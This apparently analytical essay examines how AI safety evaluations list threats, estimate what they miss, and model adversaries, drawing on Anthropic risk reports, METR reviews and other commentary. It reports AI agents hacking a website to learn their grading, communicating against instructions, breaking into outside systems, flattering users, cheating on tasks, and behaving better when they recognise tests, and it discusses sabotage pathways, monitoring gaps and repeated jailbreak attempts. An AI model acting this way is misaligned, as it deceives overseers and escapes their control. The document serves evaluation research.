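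The reply is much weaker for a system that acts on its own, where what matters is how much ability the system can draw on by itself. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this may be far more than evaluators can draw out, and that such a system might also hold back if it recognised the test. Fine-tuning may force a model to show an ability if people can write training examples of it, but nobody can write examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered. How much we can conclude when such a system fails a capability test therefore depends on separate evidence that it was trying.

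## Listing the threats, and arguing that the list is long enough

Evaluators choose their tests from a list of threats, so a threat missing from the list usually goes untested, and a clean result leaves it about as likely as before. Engineers in older fields have several procedures for drawing up such lists, which start from different places and tend to miss different things.

A hypothetical product makes them easier to compare. An online shop has an AI agent that answers customers in chat, looks up their orders, reads the photos and documents they attach, and pays refunds of up to £100 without human approval.

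### Ways of finding threats

Working backwards means naming a harmful outcome, asking what could cause it, and then asking what could cause each of those causes. Engineers draw the result as a fault tree, with the outcome at the top. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. At the shop, the outcome might be "we pay out money we do not owe". The causes below it would include an agent that misreads the returns policy, a stranger who claims someone else's refund, and a customer who collects £90 from each of ten accounts. Someone reading conversations one at a time could easily miss the ten accounts, because each conversation looks acceptable.

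The *Fault Tree Handbook*, the standard reference that William Vesely and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1981, warns that a fault tree contains only causes of the event at its top, and only those the analyst finds most credible. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent whether a heater that smells of burning is safe to use, and the agent says yes. If nobody at the shop listed "a customer gets hurt" as an outcome, no tree will include the agent's answer.

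Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure and later in the standard MIL-STD-1629A, works forwards. The analyst lists the system's parts and the ways each could fail, then works out how each failure would affect the whole system. For example, the shop's refund tool might time out after paying a refund, leading the agent to try again and pay twice. The method covers broken parts thoroughly, but it usually considers failures one at a time. It is also little help when every part is working as designed, which may be true of the agent that reassures the heater's owner.

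Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which no part fails. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the conditions that lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For each control action, ask whether harm could follow from omitting it, from taking it, from taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or from stopping it too soon or too late.
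4. Work out why a controller might do that.

STPA thus starts with harmful outcomes, as a fault tree does, and then works forward through the system. One of the shop agent's control actions is to hand a conversation to a human. If the analysts ask what happens when the agent fails to do this, they get to the heater fairly quickly. But the analysis depends on the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the suppliers who write the product descriptions, the analysts will not ask what a false description could make the agent do.

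Security engineers start from somebody who wants to cause harm. An attack tree, which Bruce Schneier described in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in 1999, puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, often with a cost for each so that the analyst can find the cheapest. If the goal is to get the refund on a stranger's order, for example, the attacker could steal the stranger's password, persuade the agent, bribe an employee, or attach a receipt with instructions to the agent hidden in white text. STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft the same year, lists six kinds of attack to consider for each part of a system: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).

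A failure-mode analysis would probably miss the hidden text in the receipt, but either security method has a good chance of finding it. Neither security method would find the heater problem, because it involves no attacker. Both also require assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and resources.

A team should therefore use at least two of these approaches, but even using all of them would not remove a weakness they share. Each requires a person to write something down from memory or imagination, whether the outcome at the top, the parts of the system or the attacker's goals.

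### A coverage matrix

The shop's evaluators can find gaps in the testing by comparing their list of threats with the tests they plan to run. In the matrix below, "likely" means the test would probably raise an alarm if the threat were present, "sometimes" means it might, and an empty cell means it almost certainly would not.

| Threat | English benchmark of harmful requests | Red-team chats in English | 200 scripted refund cases | Review of 1,000 trial chats |
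|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer talks the agent into an undeserved refund | | Likely | Likely | Sometimes |
| Stranger obtains a customer's address | | Likely | | |
| Agent gives dangerous instructions on request | Likely | Likely | | |
| The same requests, made in Swahili | | | | |
| Refund tool pays twice after a time-out | | | Sometimes | |
| Receipt contains hidden instructions | | | | |
| One person collects small refunds from many accounts | | | | |
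| Agent reassures the owner of a dangerous heater | | | | |

A single empty cell may not matter, since nobody expects scripted refund cases to reveal dangerous instructions. An entirely empty row is a scope gap, and this plan has four. The double payment row has one "sometimes", which makes it a sensitivity gap.

The entries are guesses unless someone has planted examples of the threat and counted how many the test caught. The matrix also grows quickly, since eight threats in six languages, with and without attachments, make 96 rows. Evaluators will merge rows to keep the matrix readable, and merging can hide a gap. If "dangerous instructions" had been one row for all languages, it would have looked well covered.

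The same layout works for protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on the contractors' chats, even though the danger was well known and is one of the main subjects of the company's risk reports. A matrix of dangers against routes to the model would have had an empty cell where biological weapons met contractor chats.

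### A danger that OpenAI had discussed but not tested for

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

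The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It scored well on the standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave some users the new model and others the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to rely on the evaluation scores and A/B test results. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it.

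The A/B test could not fill this gap. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An A/B test also measures user approval, so a model that had learned to seek approval would tend to do well on it.

Anyone who had compared the dangers under discussion with the planned tests would have seen that no test covered sycophancy. Finding this gap did not require a new method for imagining threats. OpenAI later said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

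### Anthropic's eight pathways

A matrix can show which listed threats have no test, but not which threats are missing from the list. Concluding that a system is safe therefore requires a separate argument that the missing threats matter little. Anthropic makes such an argument in its February 2026 case that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own. The case lists eight pathways to harm and, for each, rates how much assurance comes from the model's apparent lack of harmful goals and how much from monitoring.

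| Pathway | Assurance from lack of harmful goals | Assurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaving weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying a model to an outside server and running it there | Moderate | Moderate |
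| Running unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak |

None of these is a catastrophe in itself, but Anthropic reasons that a catastrophe from sabotage would nearly always pass through some such outcome first. It expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to come through these eight or through similar outcomes that the same mitigations would address. It therefore calls the eight "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each gives reasonably high assurance against catastrophe overall.

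Anthropic writes that it does not believe "the space of such risks is deeply understood", and claims only that the eight pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and face similar mitigations, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. On this wording, an unlisted pathway counts as covered if the existing mitigations would deal with it, so the claim is effectively that few dangerous pathways get past the mitigations. Listing more pathways would do little to support that claim. Evidence that the mitigations stop pathways their designers did not have in mind would support it much better.

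There is a reasonable argument that they would stop many. A plan with many steps gives a model many chances to make a visible mistake, whatever the plan is for. Anthropic argues that a few clear attempts would be enough for the company to withdraw the model or watch it more closely. This reasoning is weaker for simpler plans, and weakest for harm that takes only one simple act.

The arguments against all eight pathways also rely, at least moderately, on the finding that the model appears to lack harmful goals. If that finding is wrong, all eight arguments get weaker at once, so together they give less assurance than eight independent arguments would.

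One of the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a small check on the claim about unlisted routes. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's systems because it took them for part of an exercise, which fits none of the eight descriptions. As far as Anthropic knows, the break-in had no hidden goal behind it, and monitoring missed it for months, so neither of the obstacles in the table stopped it. Anthropic's claim concerns only catastrophes, and the damage was far less than that, but the incident shows that an unlisted route need not meet the same obstacles as the listed ones.

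### "Threat modeling is sufficient"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) keeps the eight pathways and makes explicit the claim that they are enough. It divides the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models into harm that arises naturally through one of the eight pathways, harm that arises naturally by some other route, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is that the naturally arising harm by other routes is small. The defence of this claim takes up about two of the report's 186 pages. It is essentially that Anthropic has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, found these routes, and has a case against each.

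A search that finds no further routes is itself a clean result. Anthropic's staff are more likely to find a missing route because they know the company's systems better than anyone, but sharing training, tools and habits of thought makes them more likely to overlook one. The four headings under "Limitations" in the same part of the document cover hidden abilities, sudden changes with scale, models that recognise tests, and misalignment that appears only in narrow contexts, but not the possibility of a missing route.

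METR examined the whole misalignment argument, including Claim 7. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and made no redactions. METR had more material when it reviewed Anthropic's February case about automated research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

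That difference in access matters a lot for this claim. Reviewers who have only a document can check whether its argument is coherent, but to find a route it leaves out, they would probably need to know which systems a model can reach and which of those nobody watches. The October review is therefore weak evidence that the list is long enough, even where it is good evidence about other steps in the argument.

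The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), rejects Claim 7 outright. He thinks the eight pathways are a reasonable list of things that could go wrong, but denies that ruling them out rules out everything else. His objection borrows from machine learning, where researchers judge a model on a held-out test set of examples that played no part in its training. If Anthropic built its mitigations with the eight pathways in mind, success against them shows little about a ninth.

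Anthropic could test this objection by asking people who had no part in designing the mitigations to write new pathways, then working out how many the existing mitigations would stop. If these outsiders wrote 20 and the mitigations stopped them all, up to 14 percent of such pathways could still get through, by the zero-failure formula. The result would also cover only the kinds of pathways those outsiders could think of. It would still be better evidence than asking the people who wrote the original list to think again.

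Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, although the eight pathways do not deal directly with cyberattacks. Raising the rating was reasonable, but it means that events outside the list changed Anthropic's estimate of the total risk.

A missing pathway matters more when the mitigations work well against the listed ones. A list that covers "the vast majority" of the risk before mitigation may therefore cover very little of what remains afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eight listed pathways carry 95 percent of the risk before mitigation, and the mitigations remove 99 percent of that but nothing from the unlisted 5 percent. About 6 percent of the original risk remains, and 84 percent of the remainder comes from unlisted pathways. Cutting the remaining risk from the eight listed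 pathways by another factor of ten would only lower the total from 5.95 to 5.1 percent of the original risk.

### Routes that nobody imagined

Barnett and Thiergart worry that capable systems may achieve a goal in a way no human would think of. This worry applies to the list of threats as much as to the tests, and events in 2026 gave it some support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to message each other, although their instructions restricted such contact.

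Whether a list of threats is complete depends on how general its entries are. Probably no one had listed "agents leave messages on an old wiki", but many people would have listed "agents communicate in ways we do not monitor". An entry as broad as "the AI causes harm" covers everything, but no one could design a test from it. "The agent posts on a wiki" would be easy to test, but it leaves out thousands of other websites. Completeness is easiest to believe for broad categories, and nearly all tests cover narrow ones, so evaluators also have to argue that the narrow case they tested represents the rest of its category.

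Kapoor and Narayanan dispute a stronger form of the worry, that the list of risks is endless. They think many people in AI safety treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because they assume this. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. They also point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If that pattern holds, a list that starts out too short can still grow before an agent causes serious harm.

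There are two reasons against relying on this. First, they concede that their earlier work paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, which is when these incidents happened. Second, the people who keep a list can add only the incidents they hear about. Gaikwad cites research showing that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so harms to people elsewhere are less likely to enter them.

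The incidents support Anthropic's kind of argument on one point. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An agent with no internet connection cannot attack an outside website, even if nobody foresaw why it would want to. Such a barrier works against routes that no one has listed, as long as someone checks that it is in place.

### Estimating what a search has missed

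Evaluators can get a rough figure for what their search has missed from the findings they already have. Alan Turing worked out the method as a codebreaker during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next finding belongs to a category nobody has seen is about

number of categories seen exactly once ÷ total number of findings

Suppose a red team has recorded 200 harmful outputs and sorted them into categories, and 12 of the categories contain only one output. The Good–Turing estimate is 12 ÷ 200, so there is about a 6 percent chance that the next harmful output will fall into a new category.

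This works because 12 of the 200 outputs are alone in their categories, so each of those 12 categories would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199 outputs. The estimate assumes that the next finding is as likely to belong to a new category as an output picked at random from the 200. The estimate is imprecise. If another six categories contain two outputs each, a formula that the statistician Warren Esty published in 1983 gives a 95 percent range of roughly 1 to 11 percent.

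The figure applies only to more searching of the same kind. If all 200 outputs came from chats in English, it is an estimate for the next harmful output from an English chat and doesn't cover Swahili or hidden text in receipts. A low estimate can also give false reassurance if the search was narrow. An automated attacker that repeats one successful trick 10,000 times will produce hardly any categories with a single finding, so the estimate will be close to zero. Human testers inflate the estimate if they drop a category after finding one example, because this leaves many categories with a single finding.

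The estimate measures how often new kinds of harm will turn up, not how bad they will be. It also depends on how analysts sort the harms, because splitting categories more finely produces more categories with only one member. Evaluators who want to compare two models, or two months of testing, have to settle on one set of categories first.

Comparing two teams avoids some of these problems. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many animals in a second catch have marks. Suppose one red team finds 30 categories of harm and another, working separately, finds 24, of which 18 are also on the first team's list. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all categories, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together the teams have found 36, so about four are missing.

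This calculation assumes that a category one team found was no easier than average for the other team to find. Teams with the same training will find the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missing categories too low. The calculation is therefore more reliable when the teams have little in common, but it still cannot count harms that neither team had any chance of finding.

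### How car makers and nuclear regulators handle the unknown

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though no part has failed, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. The developer tests the vehicle in the known hazardous scenarios and changes the design to address them. The developer also searches for unknown hazardous scenarios through long drives on public roads and randomly varied simulations, and each discovery moves a scenario into the known area. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is below a limit the developer set beforehand, but not proof that the unknown area is empty.

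"Unknown" here means unknown to the developer, and what a developer has overlooked may be ordinary. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. US accident investigators found that the driving software was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Test drives sample ordinary traffic, so they are good at finding hazards that arise in it. AI developers can similarly use trials to sample ordinary use. This method works less well for finding threats from attackers, who look for scenarios that a random sample would rarely contain, and from models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

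NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk analysis, first published in 2009, distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model, uncertainty about whether the model is right, and "completeness uncertainty", which concerns contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Analysts may knowingly leave out a risk, such as earthquakes, to save work. They can then show that the omitted risk is too small to affect the decision, or calculate an upper limit for it. The guidance offers no formula for omissions that nobody knows about. Regulators rely instead on safety margins and on defence in depth, meaning several barriers that do not all fail for the same reason.

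This rests on an argument from 1978, when a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the Commission's first large study of reactor accidents. The group concluded that no analyst could ever show such a list to be complete in the mathematical sense, but that an analyst could reasonably show that the omissions contributed little. Anthropic's claim to cover the vast majority of the risk is of this kind, so it is a reasonable thing to argue. But a reactor also has a containment building, which holds back radioactive material regardless of which chain of events released it, up to the pressure the building can bear. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was the lack of an internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected.

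### Scoring the discovery of new harms

Gaikwad proposes reporting two scores for red-teaming: how efficiently testers search within a stated threat model, and how fast they uncover categories of harm that nobody had catalogued. Automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than human ones on standard benchmarks, faster and at lower cost, but Gaikwad disagrees with people who conclude that the humans are no longer needed. Gaikwad argues that a benchmark fixes the list of harms in advance, so a higher score shows a more thorough search of that list but doesn't show what the list lacks.

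Part of the support comes from the history of cryptography. Automated codebreaking improved for decades, but according to Gaikwad it never led to attacks that recover a key from a device's computation time or power use. Researchers with different backgrounds discovered those attacks. For AI, Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from questions that 155 African experts wrote in their own fields. Its results showed that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

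Gaikwad's multilingual experiment found known harms in new languages. This widens the conditions under test but adds no category to the list, so the experiment does not test the proposal directly. The claim that automation cannot find missing categories concerns attackers that work from a fixed list, but an AI model asked to criticise the list itself might do well. Gaikwad says it would count against the claim if an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do.

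The second score would also need rules, because a team that earns credit for each new category has a reason to split one harm into five or to report trivial ones. Someone outside the team would have to decide what counts as new and weight each discovery by how much harm it could do. With these rules, the two scores could give the developer different information. If a red team broke a model in 900 of 1,000 attempts and every success fell into a category already on the list, the developer would learn a lot about how weak the model's protections were but almost nothing about whether the list was long enough.

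## Assumptions about the adversary

When a red team fails to break a model, it shows that people with the team's skills, access and time could not break the model. How reassuring this is depends on how real attackers compare with the team. An adversary assumption is an evaluator's premise about the attacker, stated or unstated, and it has five parts.

| Part | What it fixes | Example: someone who wants a chatbot's help with a pathogen |
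|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker would count as success | Usable instructions for a known pathogen |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the subject, the model and its protections | An undergraduate science degree and whatever a web search turns up |
| Access | Which version of the model the attacker can reach, and what they can do to it | The public chat product, without fine-tuning |
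| Resources | Skill, money, helpers and time | One person, modest savings, six months |
| Number of attempts | How often the attacker can try before somebody stops them | As many as they like until the developer closes the account |

Changing any one assumption about the adversary can turn a pass into a failure. The effect is easiest to calculate for the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A filter that lets through one attempt in a thousand will stop 99.9 percent of people who try once, but someone who tries a thousand times has a 63 percent chance of getting through. John Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o answered 89 percent of a set of harmful requests when they tried each request up to 10,000 times.

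### Why security engineers fix the attacker first

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't easily replace a whole system that spies have copied. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes the attacker knows almost everything, so that the claim of security still holds if the design leaks.

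Machine learning researchers were slow to adopt this habit. In the 2010s they discovered that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and many of them proposed defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. They used only the powers that the defences' designers had said an attacker might have. The designers had tested against weaker attackers than the ones they described.

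Carlini and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that anyone who proposes a defence should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely enough for others to prove their claims about it false. A chatbot may be safe from a person who asks once and gives up, but not from an expert who has a copy and can retrain it. The claim "this model is safe from misuse" can therefore be true for some attackers and false for others, and readers can't assess it without knowing which attackers it covers.

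### When the attacker has the weights

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution, before deciding whether the model needed them. The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, smaller models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge against an earlier version of the safeguards, trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 who got an answer to the first, four got answers to all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more.

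An attacker with the same goal, knowledge, resources and number of attempts, but who also has the model's weights, can run the model on their own computer without classifiers and fine-tune away its trained refusals. The 33 hours are then no guide to how long the attack would take. In a footnote to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic accepts that its red-teaming tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation.

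Smaller changes in access matter too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A red team's failure to get past Fable's safeguards shows little about what a Mythos user could do, so the safety case for Mythos depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

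The 2025 challenge also gave its participants an automatic grader, which real attackers lack. It told them how good their answers were, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Without it, someone who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one would probably have taken longer. In this respect the test was harsher than a real attack, which makes the result stronger evidence, though only about the classifiers that Anthropic tested.

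### Which attackers Anthropic includes

ASL-3 is meant to resist persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the model weights from most thieves, and these aims involve different adversaries.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person seeking help with a weapon | Basic technical background; needs dozens of answers over weeks or months | The same |
| Thieves in scope | Criminal and activist hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, state programmes using untargeted methods | Most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders |
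| Thieves out of scope | State programmes that target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level means, sophisticated insiders | The same |
| Reason for leaving out state programmes | Further testing should confirm that the model adds little to their ability to do harm | Stopping them would take more security than Anthropic has achieved |

The excluded groups stayed the same, but the reason changed. The 2025 reason is a claim about the model that testers can check. The reason Anthropic gave in February 2026 is candid, but it gives no grounds for thinking a theft by these groups would do little harm.

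The wording also changed what the exclusions apply to. In 2025 Anthropic listed them under the standard for protecting the weights, but an appendix to the February document applies them to both aims of ASL-3. Read literally, this means Anthropic makes no claim about how well its misuse safeguards would resist a state programme targeting the company. The February description of weight security covers non-state attackers and excludes states with advanced methods, so a state programme that sends ordinary phishing emails, which was in scope in 2025, now fits neither category.

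Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition is based on access rather than skill, so a careless or bribed employee with that access counts, however little they know about hacking. The size of the excluded group therefore depends on how many people hold such permissions, and it can grow without anyone editing the document.

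State attackers were still out of scope in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than any it had released. Mowshowitz objects that the theft of this model would be extremely bad. This is a good objection because the 2025 reason for excluding state attackers weakens as models improve. A government that would have gained little from stealing Claude Opus 4 might gain a lot from stealing its successors.

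Anthropic has also changed its description of the more capable misuser. In February 2026, a model met its threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By August, a model had to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might well have put the models over the February threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies the new test and concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short. It also concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon.

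The most disputable assumption is that the misuser needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore concentrates on "universal" jailbreaks, techniques that get past the protections for most questions in a subject, and worries less about single leaks. It admits it can't be confident about this assumption. A novice might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and Anthropic is less sure its protections would stop this, although the classifiers aim to block short requests too. Mowshowitz thinks this case is more likely than Anthropic does. If someone is stuck at only one or two points in a long project, one good answer might be enough for them to continue.

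### Fifty thousand people with another way in

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists seven ways a misuser might get help from the model. They might use a publicly known jailbreak, find one, or buy one. They might exploit an exemption that Anthropic grants to trusted customers, steal the weights, or use a copy that somebody else stole. They might also piece together what they need from harmless-looking questions. The list doesn't include getting a job that involves talking to the model.

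Contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers on what the company calls human feedback platforms. From May 2025, when the classifiers were introduced, to April 2026, none of these conversations passed through them. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of misuser it worries about. It also thinks such a person could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer.

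The cause was a flag meant for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. Staff searching the logs for unblocked requests would have found nothing from these platforms. Offline monitoring, which Anthropic had made a lower priority by February 2026, would have missed the problem for the same reason.

Several of Anthropic's checks came close to covering the contractors' platforms. In 2025 it promised to keep an inventory of its models across "surfaces", the places where people can use them. By February 2026 it was also sending identical test prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google, to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. These tests did not include the contractors' platforms or Microsoft's Azure, which the February inventory names as another surface for Claude Opus 4.6, though Azure may share equipment with one of the three services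 tested. The February document also describes who may use the models without classifiers: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, users of a government product who hold security clearances, and a few hundred others. There were five times as many contractors as users allowed at the life sciences company, and Anthropic now says it had not considered the contractors' platforms a source of risk.

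These checks all started from products and customers, and a contractor is neither. A written assumption about people would have been more useful:

*Nobody outside Anthropic's staff can hold an open-ended conversation with an ASL-3 model unless the classifiers are running or the person is on the list of exemptions.*

An evaluator could easily try to disprove this claim by comparing the accounts that can reach the model with the list of exemptions, or by logging in as a contractor and sending a prompt that the classifiers should block. The claim "Claude Opus 4 has classifiers", by contrast, stayed true throughout the eleven months, and testing the public product would have confirmed it every time.

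The right sentence is easy to write in hindsight, and writing it would not have been enough, because somebody also had to look for exceptions. Anthropic's wording made such a search less likely, because its standard for red-teaming concerned what attackers could get from "generally accessible systems", and a contractors' platform is not generally accessible.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence about the 62. The evidence is weaker for red-teaming, a job that Anthropic thinks a misuser could have got. Finding no misuse in 30 of the 378 transcripts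 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with misuse in as many as 34 of them, and staff could have settled the question by reading the remaining 348.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. But its own threat model covers answers collected over weeks or months, and a person can spread dozens of questions over many short conversations. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges. A better reason to think the risk was low is that very few people want to build such weapons, though that was equally true when Anthropic decided it needed the classifiers.

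### The model as the adversary

A model may also be the adversary in its own evaluation, which changes the five parts. Its goal is what the evaluators are trying to find out. Its knowledge may include published descriptions of the tests. Its access is the tools and permissions it has, and its resources include any other copies of itself that would cooperate. It can make an attempt in every conversation, although one clumsy attempt could prevent it from making any more.

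In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's August 2026 assessment describes a check of what models know about weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. The monitoring has gaps that a model aware of its situation could in principle predict, and there are simple ways to disable it. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and other models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not mention these, which is some evidence that they don't know about them. But a model that planned to use a weakness would also leave it out of its answer, so the result is much less informative about such models, which matter most. An evaluator following Kerckhoffs would assume that the model knows how the monitoring works and ask whether the monitoring would still catch anything.

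Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. It may write this in its reasoning, or the recognition may be visible only in its internal states. Awareness is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the detection probability falls:

d = r × (detection probability when the model recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (detection probability when it does not)

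Here r is the chance that a model with the dangerous tendency recognises the test. Suppose the test catches the tendency 80 percent of the time in a model that is unaware of the test, but only 5 percent of the time in one that is aware, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. If r is one half, the overall detection rate d is 42.5 percent. A clean result then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to 6.3 percent, compared with 2.3 percent if r were zero. A dangerous model has more reason to look for signs of a test, so the recognition rate among ordinary models may underestimate r.

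In one experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any means, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and then gave it coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model cheated significantly less when Anthropic framed the task as a test for cheating, and often reasoned that the desired behaviour was not to cheat. The same framing made no significant difference to the model before this training. A test with an obvious purpose would therefore have understated the difference between the two models, because the framing changed the behaviour of the more dangerous one.

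Meta's Muse Spark recognised, without being told, that it was being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong essay, describes an Apollo Research evaluation in which the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". Apollo had not seen a higher rate of stated awareness in any model. Such awareness may be hard to remove through training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes a small training run in which awareness rose even though the researchers had first filtered out every example that mentioned being tested.

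Anthropic now measures a model's awareness of being tested from its internal states. An investigator with tools for reading those states examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the model's belief that it is being tested to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

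These are Anthropic's figures, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In it, cheema objects that the wording leaves it unclear how common awareness is, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on the model's behaviour.

The complaint about behaviour is more serious. A score of 6 shows that awareness affected a choice, but not whether the model chose to behave better, behave worse, or just mention the test. Awareness was associated with worse behaviour when Anthropic re-created its cybersecurity incidents, so evaluators cannot assume that it always makes a model look safer.

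The effect of discarding the 43 percent also depends on which transcripts they are. Suppose an audit has 1,000 clean transcripts, and an evaluator discards the 430 that awareness influenced. If those 430 are a random selection, the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour rises only from about 0.3 to about 0.5 percent. But if, as seems likely, the scenarios that the model recognises as tests are mostly those with the greatest opportunity for harm, the other 570 transcripts contain little evidence about the behaviour the audit was meant to detect.

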